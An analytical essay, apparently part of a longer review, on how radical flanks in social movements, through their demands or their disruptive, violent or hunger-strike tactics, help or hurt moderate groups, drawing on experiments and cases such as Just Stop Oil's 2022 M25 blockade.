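The radicals in Gupta's game make no choices, and their power does not affect the outcome. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* models a confrontational activist and a cooperative one facing two firms, and tests the model in an online experiment. The more harm the confrontational activist could do, the more participants offered to work with the cooperative one, which suggests that a more threatening flank could raise the chance of concession. *Strength in Weakness*, a conference paper, argues nearly the opposite, that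 weak flanks make the center look moderate while strong ones damage the movement's credibility and provoke a backlash. Both could be right if the experiment captures what a firm will concede to avoid trouble and the conference paper captures how a wider public reacts.

Gupta also assumes that the two wings compete. Ellefsen has suggested that they may cooperate, in which case a public denunciation could be part of an arrangement between them. Rooney found no sign of such an arrangement between the NAACP and the Panthers, but had no access to any private communication. Repression also may not end the contest. In Ellefsen's study of SHAC, it radicalized some activists and left the targeted companies worse off.

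The most important omission is that "separating" can mean rejecting a flank's tactics while sharing its goals, or rejecting its goals as well. Roy Wilkins, the leader of the NAACP, rejected both. He called Black Power "the father of hatred and the mother of violence", which was partly a complaint about its methods, and said it could only be another form of segregation, which was a complaint about its aims. Many moderates could object only to a flank's methods. *A Quantitative Reevaluation of Radical Flank Effects within Nonviolent Campaigns* (2015) is about such movements, in which a largely nonviolent majority and a radical flank want the same thing.

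When moderates and radicals have the same goals, a concession to the moderates may also give the radicals what they asked for. The whole movement then gains, even if the radicals lose members and money. Gupta's positive effect requires a benefit that goes only to the moderates, such as a smaller reform that leaves the radicals unsatisfied or a seat in negotiations from which the radicals are excluded.

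This changes the moderates' calculation. If a concession is worth 2 to them instead of 3, and the target is 80% likely to be strong, separating from the flank benefits them only if it raises the chance of concession from 10% to more than about 24%. Condemning violence may not raise it that much when the target finds the demand itself too damaging to grant. Moderates who share a flank's lawful methods but want less have no conduct to condemn, so they can distance themselves only from the demand.

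## How a more radical demand affects moderates

A radical flank that campaigns lawfully can still help or hurt moderates through its demands. In *The McKibben effect*, Roberts (2017) gives an example from drug policy. People who campaign to legalize cocaine might make legalizing marijuana seem like the safe choice, or they might make "legalization" of any kind sound radical.

A more radical demand can affect moderates in at least three ways. It can change how extreme other demands seem, widen the range of compromises a government or company considers, or introduce new arguments that moderates can adopt. A demand may have one of these effects without the others.

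### Shifting the scale

People judge how far a demand goes partly by comparing it with the most extreme demand they know of. If that demand is 40 on some scale, a demand of 30 is three-quarters of the way to the top. After another group asks for 100, the same demand of 30 is less than a third of the way. *The Interdependence of Perceived Ideological Positions* (Waismel-Manor and Simonovits, 2017) points to similar findings in research on vision, pain and marketing, where people pick out what they take to be the extremes and judge everything else within that range.

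Moderates benefit from a more radical demand only if their audience hears both demands and sees them as different positions on the same issue. Many people never hear the radical demand. Others hear it but treat the two groups as one, and this assimilation may cancel the contrast between them.

A simple model illustrates how the two processes combine. The status quo is at 0, the moderate demand at 30 and the radical demand at 100. An audience that has heard only from the moderates compares their demand with the status quo, so it seems 30 points away. If the radical demand gets people used to the idea of change and moves their reference point to 10, the moderate demand seems only 20 points away. But if people also associate the moderates with the radicals and perceive the moderate demand as 37, it seems 27 points away. The radical flank still helps the moderates, but by 3 points instead of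 10.

| Perceived moderate demand | Distance from a reference point of 10 | Compared with no flank |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 10 points closer |
| 37 | 27 | 3 points closer |
| 40 | 30 | No change |
| 45 | 35 | 5 points further away |

If contrast moves the reference point by *c* and assimilation moves the perceived demand by *a*, the apparent distance between them changes by *a* − *c*. The net effect is negative when *a* is larger than *c*, which here happens when people perceive the moderate demand as more than 40.

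People might perceive 37 instead of 30 because they suspect that the moderate demand is only a first step. If they see a 10% chance that granting it will lead to the radical demand, they expect an outcome of 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 100 = 37. The flank starts to hurt the moderates when that chance exceeds one in seven, or about 14%.

A more radical demand does not necessarily help moderates more. Suppose that the reference point always moves a tenth of the way to the radical demand, and that people see a 20% chance of the moderate demand leading to the radical one. If the radicals ask for 50, the moderate demand looks like 34 and seems 29 points away, so the flank helps slightly. If they ask for 60, the effects cancel out. If they ask for 100, the moderate demand looks like 44 and seems 34 points away, so the flank hurts. This calculation assumes that people are equally suspicious in each case, but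 they may find it harder to believe that a modest reform will lead to 100 than to 50.

Waismel-Manor and Simonovits tested for contrast in three experiments embedded in Israeli opinion surveys before the 2009 and 2015 elections. Respondents judged the ideological positions of several candidates or parties, and the researchers varied which ones appeared on the list. Respondents consistently saw a candidate or party as more centrist when a more extreme one on the same side was also listed.

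Candidates compete for votes, so voters have a reason to tell them apart. People have less reason to distinguish between two groups that campaign for the same cause, so the experiments may overstate the contrast a movement can expect. Respondents may also have changed how they used the scale without changing their view of the candidate. Someone who would normally rate a candidate 6 out of 7 for extremism might give him a 5 to leave room for a more extreme rival.

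### From perception to support

In six survey experiments in the United States, respondents considered lists of policies. Some lists included an extreme liberal or conservative proposal, which made mainstream policies on the same side look more centrist and increased support for them. Respondents' own views on the issues showed no sign of changing, so the mainstream policies probably gained support because they seemed closer to what respondents already wanted.

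If that explanation is right, contrast with a more radical demand should do little to make a moderate one appealing to people whose own views are extreme. A voter who wants to abolish fossil fuels has no reason to like a carbon tax more because it looks centrist, and may like it less. The women who avoided NOW because they thought it "reformist" had a similar reaction.

A change in perception may also be too small to change anyone's decision. In the model, suppose that a voter supports any demand that seems less than 25 points away. Without a flank, the moderate demand seems 30 points away, so she rejects it. Contrast alone would reduce the distance to 20 and persuade her, but with assimilation as well, the distance is 27 and she still rejects it. A researcher would find a positive flank effect by asking her how extreme the demand was, but no effect by asking whether she supported it.

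People can also support a proposal without supporting the group that makes it. A voter might decide that a carbon tax is reasonable and still distrust an environmental group that she associates with calls to end capitalism. The American respondents judged policies, not organizations, so they had less reason to link a mainstream proposal to the people behind the extreme one. In experiments that vary a radical flank's goals separately from its tactics, radical goals have had only weak effects on support for moderate groups.

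Radicals may take some of the support that moderates would otherwise gain. *Seemingly More Extreme* reports nine studies of consumer choice with 9,671 participants. People chose more extreme products when they had more options, because a larger set often contained several extreme products, which made each one seem less extreme. If voters behave like shoppers, a second group making a radical demand could make the first seem less extreme, and some people might then support the radical demand instead of the moderate one.

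Moderates can try to limit assimilation by distancing themselves from the radicals. In *They're going too far*, a preregistered experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, moderate climate activists gained public support when they did so. But the radicals in that experiment differed from the moderates in their tactics. Moderates probably have more trouble distancing themselves from a demand they partly share.

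### Widening the range of compromise

Activists often say that a radical demand shifts the "Overton window", the range of policies the public finds acceptable at a given time. The term is named after the policy analyst Joseph Overton. *Strategies for preventing and reversing polarized online discourse* (2026) simulates two versions of the window. The "soft" window is the range of attitudes a person remembers others expressing, while the "hard" window has a fixed width. People in the simulation are penalized for expressing an attitude outside either window.

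Suppose that the most ambitious attitude anyone has expressed is 2, and that the hard window ends at 3. The first person to express a 3 incurs the soft penalty. But if a radical has already expressed a 4 and incurred both penalties, other people can express a 3 without penalty. They still incur the hard penalty if they go above 3, no matter how many radicals speak. These are the rules of a simulation, not evidence about how real people behave. In the simulation, the radical, by taking both penalties, lets people with milder views say what they may already have thought in private.

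A radical demand can also narrow the range of acceptable proposals, though the image of a window makes this easy to overlook. A sweeping proposal may alarm opponents into organizing against smaller reforms. Busy officials may also hear one idea that sounds unreasonable and decide that everyone on that side is unreasonable.

Even if a radical demand becomes acceptable to discuss, a government or company does not have to offer more. A company that always settled halfway between zero and the demand would give 15 if moderates demanded 30, and 50 if radicals demanded 100, which is more than the moderates had asked for. But few negotiators would keep to this rule for long, since anyone could exploit it by asking for more.

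The target needs some reason to take the radical demand seriously. In *The Radical Flank Revisited*, Grandy and Hiatt (2023) explain that targets prefer to concede nothing, but may settle with moderates to avoid larger concessions later or to resolve a crisis the radicals caused. A lawful flank causes fewer crises, so its effect on bargaining depends mostly on the target's fear that the flank might win.

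That fear has to be fairly strong. Suppose the points on the scale measure the target's losses, and the moderates have no chance of winning by themselves. If the target thinks refusing every demand gives the radicals a 40% chance of winning, its expected loss from refusing is 40. If giving the moderates their 30 would cut that chance to 5%, the expected loss from conceding is 30 + 0.05 × 70 = 33.5, so the target should concede. If conceding would only cut the chance to 20%, the expected loss would be 44, and the target should refuse.

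A demand that required no effort or sacrifice to make may barely affect these estimates. If the target thinks the radicals have a 1% chance of winning, refusing has an expected loss of only 1, and the target has no reason to give up 30 to avoid that. Doubling the demand doesn't help the radicals if it halves their chance of success. A legislator, for instance, will learn little about how people will vote from their signatures on a petition to halt frontier AI if signing it takes ten seconds. Lawful radicals can make their demands more credible by winning elections, bringing strong lawsuits or raising enough money to put a measure on the ballot.

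Moderates can also fail to gain from a radical demand when the target has no power to grant it. Grandy and Hiatt note that radicals typically ask for more than a regulatory agency can offer. The agency may find moderates easier to deal with because it can act on their formal complaints. But it has little reason to fear a demand that only a legislature could grant, unless the radicals can damage the agency in some other way.

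There is little evidence on how lawful demands affect bargaining. Grandy and Hiatt cite research on Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protest movement against economic inequality. That research found that the movement's anarchist positions helped more moderate socialists put income inequality on the political agenda. But Occupy also camped in public squares, so the case does not isolate the effect of its demands. Getting an issue onto the agenda is also much less than winning a concession.

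Russell Train, who ran the US Environmental Protection Agency in the 1970s, said that the environmentalist David Brower "makes it so easy for the rest of us to be reasonable". The management scholars Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman quote him in The Conversation's *How Bill McKibben's radical idea of fossil-fuel divestment transformed the climate debate*. Train's joke is direct evidence that an official noticed the contrast between Brower and more moderate environmentalists, but it does not establish that moderates won more because of it.

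### Bringing in new arguments

A radical group can also help moderates by giving them a new argument. For this to help, someone outside the radical flank has to restate the argument in terms that a wider audience accepts, and the restated version has to support what the moderates want.

Schifeling and Hoffman studied a campaign that seems to have supplied such arguments. In 2012 the environmentalist Bill McKibben called the fossil-fuel industry "Public Enemy Number One" in *Rolling Stone*. His organization, 350.org, worked with students to press universities to sell their investments in fossil-fuel companies. Other activists had argued for controls on carbon without singling out an industry as the enemy. The campaign had little visible effect on the companies' share prices. Roberts reports that 749 institutions, with investments worth about $5.53 trillion, were participating by September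 2017, but most of that money was presumably never in fossil fuels.

Schifeling and Hoffman looked for an effect on public debate instead. They used software to analyze about 42,000 articles from 300 newspapers between 2011 and 2015 and drew a network map of the main actors and issues, according to the University of Michigan's *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate*. Roberts writes that they first tracked mentions of McKibben, 350.org and divestment, then examined how the demand spread without its sponsors' names, and finally looked for other changes in the debate.

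Before the second half of 2012, liberal and conservative issues were about equally central to the network, and the radical flank was on its edge. The flank and the liberal issues then rose together and dominated the network in 2013. They declined from late 2014 to mid-2015, but remained more central than at the start. The scores of liberal issues grew by 97% on average, and the score for a carbon tax grew by 134%.

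The campaign's argument also changed as it spread. McKibben had made a moral case against the industry. Financial publications such as *The Economist* and *Bloomberg* discussed "stranded assets", meaning reserves of coal, oil and gas that could lose their value if governments limited emissions. Investors, insurers and the governor of the Bank of England took up the idea as a warning about financial risk. The argument gained a more respectable audience, but the change may have hurt the moderates somewhat, because an investor who worries about stranded assets can sell her shares without supporting a carbon tax.

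The scores measure prominence, not approval. Roberts mentions that the analysis used eigenvectors, which network researchers commonly use to score an item highly when it is linked to other high-scoring items. A carbon tax's score could therefore rise because journalists mentioned it in the same articles as divestment, even if the people they quoted opposed both. Other researchers gave people information about the divestment movement and found little evidence that this increased support for climate policies.

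It is also uncertain how much of the change McKibben caused. Carbon taxes, severe weather and carbon pollution were among the issues that moved toward the center. Hurricane Sandy hit New York in October 2012, and President Obama announced a plan to cut carbon pollution in June 2013. Either event could have changed the coverage without a divestment campaign. Dordi, Krueger and colleagues (2025) treat McKibben's framing as the start of a major shift in how people discussed the industry, but note that the framing built on earlier criticism of the industry's role in spreading doubt about climate science.

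The flank involved radical tactics as well as a radical demand. In 2011 McKibben had helped lead sit-ins outside the White House against the Keystone XL oil pipeline, at which police arrested more than 1,000 people. Any newspaper analysis that tracks McKibben and 350.org will therefore combine the effects of his demands with those of his earlier tactics.

Schifeling and Hoffman compare McKibben's campaign with Naomi Klein's 2014 book *This Changes Everything*, which blamed capitalism for climate change and had much less effect on the debate. They suggest that a radical idea must be close enough to mainstream views for others to translate it into their own terms. An investor can use the idea that oil reserves may lose their value, but has little use for a call to "shred capitalism". This explanation is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. McKibben had an organization and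 students on many campuses, while Klein's message came in a book. Her book also appeared late in the period they studied, which left less time for others to adapt its arguments.

Roberts cautions against assuming that the findings apply elsewhere. In the American debate, "conservative" meant denying the problem and "liberal" meant favoring almost any policy response, so a demand to abolish fossil fuels looked unusually extreme. Roberts also notes that the data end in 2015, before Donald Trump's election, so they cannot show whether the change lasted.

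Newspaper coverage does not show whether moderate organizations themselves adopted the new arguments. In the comparative history that Faunalytics summarizes, a dissertation, Dillard studied this question using what the Humane Society and the Sierra Club published between 1970 and 2000. Dillard distinguishes moderates, who accept the existing relationship between humans and animals or the earth, from radicals, who want to change it fundamentally. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) and Earth First! argued that animals and the earth have the same kind of value as humans, and Dillard looked for traces of this argument in the moderates' later campaign materials.

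This method is useful because it tracks the argument from one group to another. If the Sierra Club had begun to question human superiority only after Earth First! did, influence would be a reasonable explanation, though not the only one. Faunalytics notes that Dillard did not set out to establish causation. PETA and Earth First! both began in 1980, the year Ronald Reagan won the presidency, so a change in the moderates' language soon afterwards could have been a response to a hostile government. Comparing the two cases cannot rule this out because their timing is the same.

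The choice of organizations also limits the conclusions. Dillard picked the Humane Society and the Sierra Club partly because both kept introducing new arguments as they aged, contrary to a common view that established groups drift toward the status quo. Even evidence that radicals influenced both groups would not show how often moderates ignore the radicals in their movement.

Moderates who adopt a radical argument may also come to want more. In the earlier model, contrast moved the audience's reference point from 0 to 10. If the moderates then raised their demand from 30 to 40 and there was no assimilation, the new demand would seem 30 points away, as the old one did before the flank appeared. In a survey, the moderates would look no milder than before, even though they could now ask for a third more without looking more extreme.

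## How more disruptive action affects moderates

A flank can also differ from the moderates only in how it acts. People can ignore a demand they dislike, but a disruptive action harms or inconveniences somebody whether or not they care about the demand. Moderates can gain or lose from this in two ways. The public may judge the people who took the action, and then judge the moderates by comparison or association. The disruption may also change what the target does, even if public opinion stays the same.

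### Who bears the cost

A hunger strike and a motorway blockade rank equally in Chenoweth and Schock's ordering of methods because both are nonviolent direct action. They could still affect moderates very differently, since a hunger strike harms the people taking part and a blockade disrupts other people's travel.

| Tactic | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|
| Hunger strike | The striker |
| Blockade | Bystanders, the target, or both |
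| Property damage | The owner, usually the target |
| Violence | The people the attackers hurt or threaten |

This ranking does not follow severity, since a hunger striker can die, while a company may need only an afternoon to wash off spray paint. Blockades also affect different people depending on what the activists block. The Carnegie Endowment's *Why Don't More Climate Activists Turn to Sabotage?* (2025) includes a photograph of German activists in 2019 on a railway that carried coal from a nearby mine. That blockade presumably affected the coal industry most. When the British climate group Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, the motorway around London, in November 2022, it mostly affected drivers.

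Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025) argue in *Worth the Risk?* that blocking traffic makes it especially hard to win sympathy. The drivers look like hostages in a conflict between the protesters and an absent government. Even people who agree with the protesters' demand may side with the drivers.

Just Stop Oil's campaigns allow a rough comparison. In April 2022 the group blocked oil depots, and polling by Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, found no harm to public support for climate policies. After the M25 blockade, people whose awareness of the group had grown tended to support climate policies slightly less, though this could easily be chance. Social Change Lab suggests that the April protests did better because they disrupted fewer members of the public. But more activists also took part in April, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of disrupting fewer people from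 the effect of having more activists.

### From the action to the headline

Lawful protest often fails because few people hear about it. Clara Vandeweerdt, discussing her study *The Activist's Trade-off*, says that non-disruptive activism causes no backlash but gets barely any attention, and that even a large peaceful march struggles to make the news (University of Copenhagen, 2025). By contrast, more than 60% of the British public had heard of Just Stop Oil by April 2022. Later that year, a video of its activists throwing soup at a Van Gogh painting got almost 50 million views on Twitter.

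People who hear about a group in this way may not learn what it wants. Climate Matters' *Study of the month* describes a 2025 analysis by Hendrik Meyer and colleagues of German news about two climate groups. Fridays for Future is known for school strikes and marches, and Last Generation for activists who glue themselves to roads. Journalists usually covered Fridays for Future in connection with its demands, but covered Last Generation mainly in terms of extremism and crime.

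This difference could help the moderates by making contrast more likely. But right-wing populist outlets tended to treat all climate protest as criminal, which gave their readers less reason to tell the groups apart. The same blockade could therefore produce contrast among readers of one newspaper and assimilation among readers of another.

Some people also assume disruption where there was none. In an experiment by Joly and colleagues, 23% of the participants who read about climate activists demonstrating in a park later recalled that the activists had blocked a street. A moderate group that holds a lawful rally may therefore face some of the backlash against a blockade it took no part in.

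### The activist's dilemma

In *The activist's dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) studied "extreme" protest actions, meaning those that observers perceive as harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both. In six experiments, participants gave less support to movements whose activists used tactics such as blocking highways or vandalizing property. In five of the six, they also gave less support to the movement's central cause. The dilemma is that such actions can raise awareness and put pressure on institutions while reducing popular support for the activists.

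Feinberg and colleagues found evidence that observers saw more disruptive action as immoral, which made them feel less emotionally connected to the movement, identify with it less and so support it less. Agreeing with the cause did little to prevent this. According to a Stanford Graduate School of Business article on the research, conservatives became less supportive of anti-abortion activists who blocked the entrance to a clinic. Liberals reacted similarly to anti-Trump protesters who stopped carloads of his supporters from reaching a campaign event.

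The researchers also surveyed 121 activists. All but seven were at least somewhat willing to take extreme action, and they expected it to increase popular support. These activists had volunteered for a pilot study and may not be typical. Willer also accepts exceptions to the dilemma, such as revolutions against repressive governments, where observers may think the government is the more immoral side.

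These findings concern support for the activists who took the action and for their cause, not for their moderate allies. The dilemma may be less severe for a movement with several groups if the public blames only the radicals for a blockade and the moderates benefit from the attention.

James Ozden, who worked on the Just Stop Oil surveys, also objects in *Feinberg et al., 2020* that an experimenter makes sure every participant reads about the protest, whereas in real life far more people hear about a disruptive protest than a quiet one. Suppose 2% of the public hears about a march, which wins over 3 in every 100 of them to the moderates, and 60% hears about a blockade, which wins over only 1 in 100. The march adds 0.06 percentage points to the moderates' support and the blockade adds 0.6, ten times as much.

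Ozden's point supports the blockaders' case only if their effect on each person is positive. If the moderates instead lose the support of 1 in every 100 people who hear about the blockade, the extra coverage lowers their support by 0.6 points. The coverage then does harm overall unless attention to the issue is valuable enough in itself to make up for the loss.

### Does the blame spread?

In recent experiments, disruption has consistently made people think worse of the action or of the activists behind it, but the results differ on how far this negative effect extends.

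Joly and colleagues recruited 1,698 people in Germany in June 2023 and gave each one of three invented news stories. In the stories, activists either demonstrated in a park beside the Transport Ministry, blocked the street next to it, or blocked the street and were attacked by an angry driver. Average support for the action, on a scale from 1 to 11, was 8.0 for the demonstration, 5.9 for the blockade and 5.6 for the blockade with the attack. Which story people read made no clear difference to their support for the activists' demands or their feelings about Fridays for Future or Last Generation.

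A single short article may be too weak to change opinions formed over years of coverage. The participants were also left-leaning volunteers, and 67% were men, though the results were similar in nearly all the subgroups the researchers checked. The experiment is fairly good evidence that one more blockade does moderates little harm in a country where people already know about the blockades, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of the first blockade.

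Nylund and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in two studies, with 178 psychology students in Australia and 511 people in the UK. Participants read about either a peaceful rally or activists who blockaded property and defaced it with spray paint. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), Nylund said that disruptive protests can alienate the public from the activists, but that the studies found no evidence that they reduce support for the wider climate movement or climate action.

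A larger French experiment had less reassuring results. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, reports that a representative sample of 8,001 people read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transportation or damage to infrastructure, or were in a control group. The extreme actions reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil-fuel companies, with larger drops for more extreme actions. They did not increase support for a more moderate climate group.

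The French experiment had almost five times as many participants as the German one, so it could detect smaller effects. This may partly explain why their results on policy differ. Neither experiment found a gain for moderate groups.

Boiled Frogs' British study *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports that reading articles about such activism raised support for environmental policy, but the share of readers who called themselves environmentalists fell by 5% from a baseline of 54%. Moderate organizations probably recruit heavily from self-described environmentalists, so they could lose members while their policies gain support.

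Chamberlain and Madsen's 2025 review of research on flank effects found that positive effects were common and that support for moderates seldom stayed the same. These findings are hard to reconcile with the German and French results. One possible reason is that researchers who find no effect are less likely to publish. The review also concluded that violence makes a negative effect more likely. Meyer suggested to Climate Matters that in Germany, where the car is a "sacred cow", blocking roads may offend people as much as violence does elsewhere.

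### The Just Stop Oil surveys

The best-known evidence that real disruption helps a moderate group comes from Just Stop Oil's blockade of the M25 in November 2022. Social Change Lab knew about the blockade in advance, so it could survey the same people before and after. YouGov interviewed 1,741 British adults on November 4. From Monday to Friday of the next week, activists climbed the gantries over the motorway and stopped the traffic. YouGov then interviewed 1,415 of the original respondents again between November 14 and 21.

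The moderate group in the surveys was Friends of the Earth, a long-established environmental organization. The share of people who said they supported it rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. Respondents whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased the most also tended to show larger increases in support for Friends of the Earth and identification with it. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues later published the research in *Nature Sustainability* as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024).

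The link with awareness matters because the overall rise could have had another cause. COP27, the United Nations climate conference, ran from November 6 to 18 and put climate change in the news. Social Change Lab argues that COP27 would have made people more favorable to climate policies as well as to Friends of the Earth. Support for climate policies did rise, but no faster among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil.

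This argument is somewhat persuasive, but it cannot rule out other explanations. Someone who followed environmental news closely that fortnight might have heard more about both groups. The first survey could also have influenced respondents, because it asked about a radical group and a moderate one together. That encourages people to compare the two and may have made them notice Just Stop Oil in the news.

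The published estimates also suggest that awareness accounts for only part of the rise. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points on the survey's scale, and each extra point of awareness was associated with 0.09 more points of support for Friends of the Earth. Multiplying these gives a gain of about 0.02 points, but support rose by 0.06. By this estimate, Just Stop Oil was responsible for about a third of the increase, or slightly less than one of the 2.6 percentage points. The true share could be larger if people reported their awareness inaccurately, because that would weaken the measured link.

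The surveys could detect only the effect of one more week of protest. Before the blockade, 87% of respondents said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, so the baseline figures already included any contrast or assimilation from its earlier actions. People might react quite differently in a country where few knew of a radical flank.

There were also signs of polarization. Among people who identified strongly with Friends of the Earth, those more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to be more supportive of climate policies. Among people who identified with it weakly, those more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to be less supportive. This pattern was clear when the researchers compared people with one another, but not when they tracked changes in each person over the fortnight. A blockade could win supporters for Friends of the Earth and still make the policies it wants harder to pass, if it also strengthens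 the opposition.

Just Stop Oil wanted the British government to stop approving new oil, gas and coal projects, which Friends of the Earth also opposed. Because the two groups differed much more in their methods than in this demand, the M25 protests are closer to a test of radical tactics than most historical cases are. But a driver who knew only Just Stop Oil's name might have thought it wanted to end all use of oil immediately. Some of the contrast between the groups could then have come from this misunderstanding of its demand rather than from its tactics.

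### The cost to the target

Disruption can also help moderates without changing what the public thinks of them or the radicals. A target that is losing money or reputation may settle with moderates if it expects this to end the disruption. Suppose that continued disruption would cost a company 50 and meeting the moderates' demand would cost it 30. If settling has an 80% chance of ending the disruption, it saves an expected 40, which is more than it costs. If the chance is only 50%, the expected saving is 25 and the company should refuse. Moderates who cannot influence the radicals therefore have less to offer.

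The effect on moderates also depends on whom the disruption hurts. A week of traffic jams hurts drivers a lot but does a government little harm unless voters blame it for the jams. If voters blame the protesters, the government may gain more from arresting them than from making the moderates an offer.

A government agency may also be able to blame someone else. Grandy and Hiatt studied this possibility using 778 applications for licenses to run American hydroelectric facilities. They counted protests reported in newspapers as radical tactics and activists' formal objections to an application as moderate ones. They considered a flank present if an application attracted both, as about 12% did. The outcome they measured was the applicant's wait for a license, which averaged 1,695 days.

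Across all the applications, the presence of a flank had no clear effect on the wait, but this average combined opposite results from different states. Grandy and Hiatt measured how much discretion regulators had by looking at state laws that protect private property, which limit what environmental agencies can do. The combination of protests and objections was associated with a wait about four years (90%) longer where regulators had more discretion, and about a year and a half (33%) shorter where they had less.

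Grandy and Hiatt argue that officials with wide discretion have to answer for their own decisions. Protests threaten their reputation, which they can protect by taking the formal objections seriously. Officials with little discretion can say they are only following the law. The elected politicians who wrote the law can then dismiss everyone who opposes the project as an extremist. Grandy and Hiatt found the same pattern when they measured discretion by the number of state agencies involved, since an agency that shares a decision can blame the others.

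The delays in states with high discretion could have arisen because controversial projects attract more opposition of every kind and take longer to approve. That would not explain the faster approvals in states with low discretion, but this finding is less certain. Only 187 of the applications were in the low-discretion group, and if 12% of those attracted both kinds of opposition, the result depends on about 22 cases.

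A longer wait is also an imperfect measure of what moderates gain, because about 88% of the applications eventually succeeded. For example, an angling club that wanted the owner to build a fish ladder gains nothing from a four-year delay if the facility then opens without the ladder.

The study does not separate tactics from goals either. Protesters typically called for regulators to reject a project or remove dams, while those who filed formal objections tended to ask for protections for the river. Grandy and Hiatt acknowledge that radical tactics and radical claims occurred together in their data. Officials may have been reacting to the prospect of losing a dam as well as to the protest.

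### Armed flanks

Violence harms its victims much more than nonviolent disruption does, and it also gives the authorities a reason to use force. Chenoweth and Schock studied 106 campaigns to test whether violence helps the people who stay unarmed. Campaigns with an armed flank succeeded somewhat less often than those without one and had about half as many participants.

Chenoweth and Schock tested for a direct effect of armed flanks using ten statistical models that controlled for factors such as the country's level of democracy, its population and the decade. Campaigns with an armed flank did worse in every model, but the difference was never statistically significant.

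Chenoweth and Schock's coefficients also allow a rough estimate of the indirect harm from lower participation. If participation causes success and armed flanks reduce participation, an armed flank would lower a typical campaign's chance of success from 54% to about 44%. Once they held participation constant, the remaining gap was only about 3 percentage points, as one would expect if nearly all the harm came through participation. But they had the necessary participation and population figures for only 61 campaigns, and armed flanks may tend to form in campaigns that are already small.

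To avoid that last problem, Chenoweth and Schock examined four campaigns in which the violence either came before the unarmed protests or began when those protests were at their peak. A shortage of protesters could not have caused the violence in these cases.

| Unarmed campaign | Armed groups | Outcome | Estimated effect of the violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 1952–61 | Emerged from within the movement | Failed | Strongly negative |
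| Burma, 1988 | Separate communist and ethnic rebels | Failed | Weakly negative |
| Philippines, 1983–86 | Separate communist rebels | Succeeded | None overall |
| South Africa, 1983–94 | Part of the movement | Succeeded | Weakly positive |

In all four countries the authorities responded with widespread repression. The armed groups did not protect the unarmed protesters or create the crisis that decided the outcome in any of them. Chenoweth and Schock reached the verdicts in the last column by counting the helpful and harmful mechanisms present, and they warn that one mechanism could matter more than several others combined.

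The contrast with the communist New People's Army made the unarmed opposition to Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines more acceptable to the country's elite and to the United States. But Chenoweth and Schock write that the elite feared the revolution the communists wanted, which is a fear of their goals. Their study includes only campaigns with maximalist aims, so the unarmed campaigns have similar goals, but the goals of the armed groups can still vary. Even this study therefore cannot show that the effects come from violence alone.

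### Why a hunger strike is different

Chenoweth and Schock compared campaigns with and without an armed flank, so their results are not evidence against every radical tactic. For example, some campaigners against frontier AI have held hunger strikes. A hunger strike does not physically harm or threaten opponents or bystanders, so Chenoweth and Schock would count the strikers as part of the unarmed campaign, and their comparison does not measure the strikers' effect.

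Hunger strikes are also unlikely to do harm in the ways that armed flanks do. Fighting makes it more dangerous for ordinary people to march, whereas a person who refuses food puts nobody else at risk. A government can use an armed attack to justify shooting at crowds, but would struggle to use a hunger strike that way. The moral reaction in the activist's dilemma should also be weaker, because the harm falls on the striker. Some people may still see the strike as blackmail, especially if they think the demand is unreasonable.

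A little direct evidence suggests that audiences see the difference. Joly and colleagues describe a 2019 laboratory study by Arves, Cunningham and McCulloch, who gave participants news stories about rebel groups. People who read that a group used hunger strikes or demonstrations thought better of it than people who learned nothing about its tactics. Blockades and sit-ins made no significant difference. Part of the benefit may have come from the word "rebel", since participants who knew nothing about the tactics could have imagined bombings, so a hunger strike by a group that nobody suspects of violence might impress people less.

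Arves and colleagues measured people's opinions of the groups themselves, so the effect on a moderate ally has to be inferred. If the public sympathizes with a hunger striker, moderates may gain from the association. But they then benefit less from the contrast with the striker, and may even look halfhearted by comparison. The target also loses little directly when someone stops eating outside its office. It has a reason to negotiate only if it cares about the striker or fears what others will think, which again depends on how many people hear about the strike.

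## Experiments that vary goals and tactics separately

Real flanks rarely differ from moderates only in goals or only in tactics, and when they do, the public may not know it. An experimenter can avoid much of this problem by inventing a group and varying its goals and tactics independently. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, did this in two online experiments with a total of 2,772 American participants. They concluded that a flank's radical tactics increase support for moderates and that its radical goals do not. Their data support the claim about tactics better than the claim about goals.

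### The groups and the texts

Each participant read about two groups in the same movement. They read about the flank first and answered questions about it, then read about a moderate group and answered the same questions. Simpson and colleagues wrote four versions of the flank, one for each combination of moderate or radical goals with moderate or radical tactics, and each participant saw only one. The description of the moderate group was the same for everyone, so if its ratings differed between participants who had read different versions, the cause had to be the flank or chance.

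One experiment was about animal rights and had 1,116 participants, recruited so that Republicans, Democrats and independents were equally represented. The other was about climate change and had 1,656.

| | Animal rights | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| **Flank's moderate goals** | Improve factory farms, and encourage people to eat less meat and buy it from farms certified as free of cruelty | Phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years |
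| **Flank's radical goals** | End all human consumption of animals and animal byproducts | End the use of all fossil fuels within a year |
| **Flank's moderate tactics** | Peaceful demonstrations, marches and teach-ins | Peaceful marches and teach-ins |
| **Flank's radical tactics** | Blocking traffic and the offices of meat producers, dousing streets and delivery trucks with blood and entrails, and sometimes advocating violence against farmers or producers | Damaging the property of fossil-fuel companies, and throwing stones and bottles at their employees' cars |
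| **The moderate group** | Raises awareness of cruelty to farm animals through demonstrations with singing, chanting and speeches | Educates the public about global warming, lobbies, petitions, demonstrates peacefully and runs local training |

In the animal rights experiment, the flank's name varied with its goals. It was called "Americans Against Animal Cruelty" when its goals were moderate and "No Animals for Food" when they were radical. The climate experiment corrected this flaw by calling the flank "Climate Action Today" in every version.

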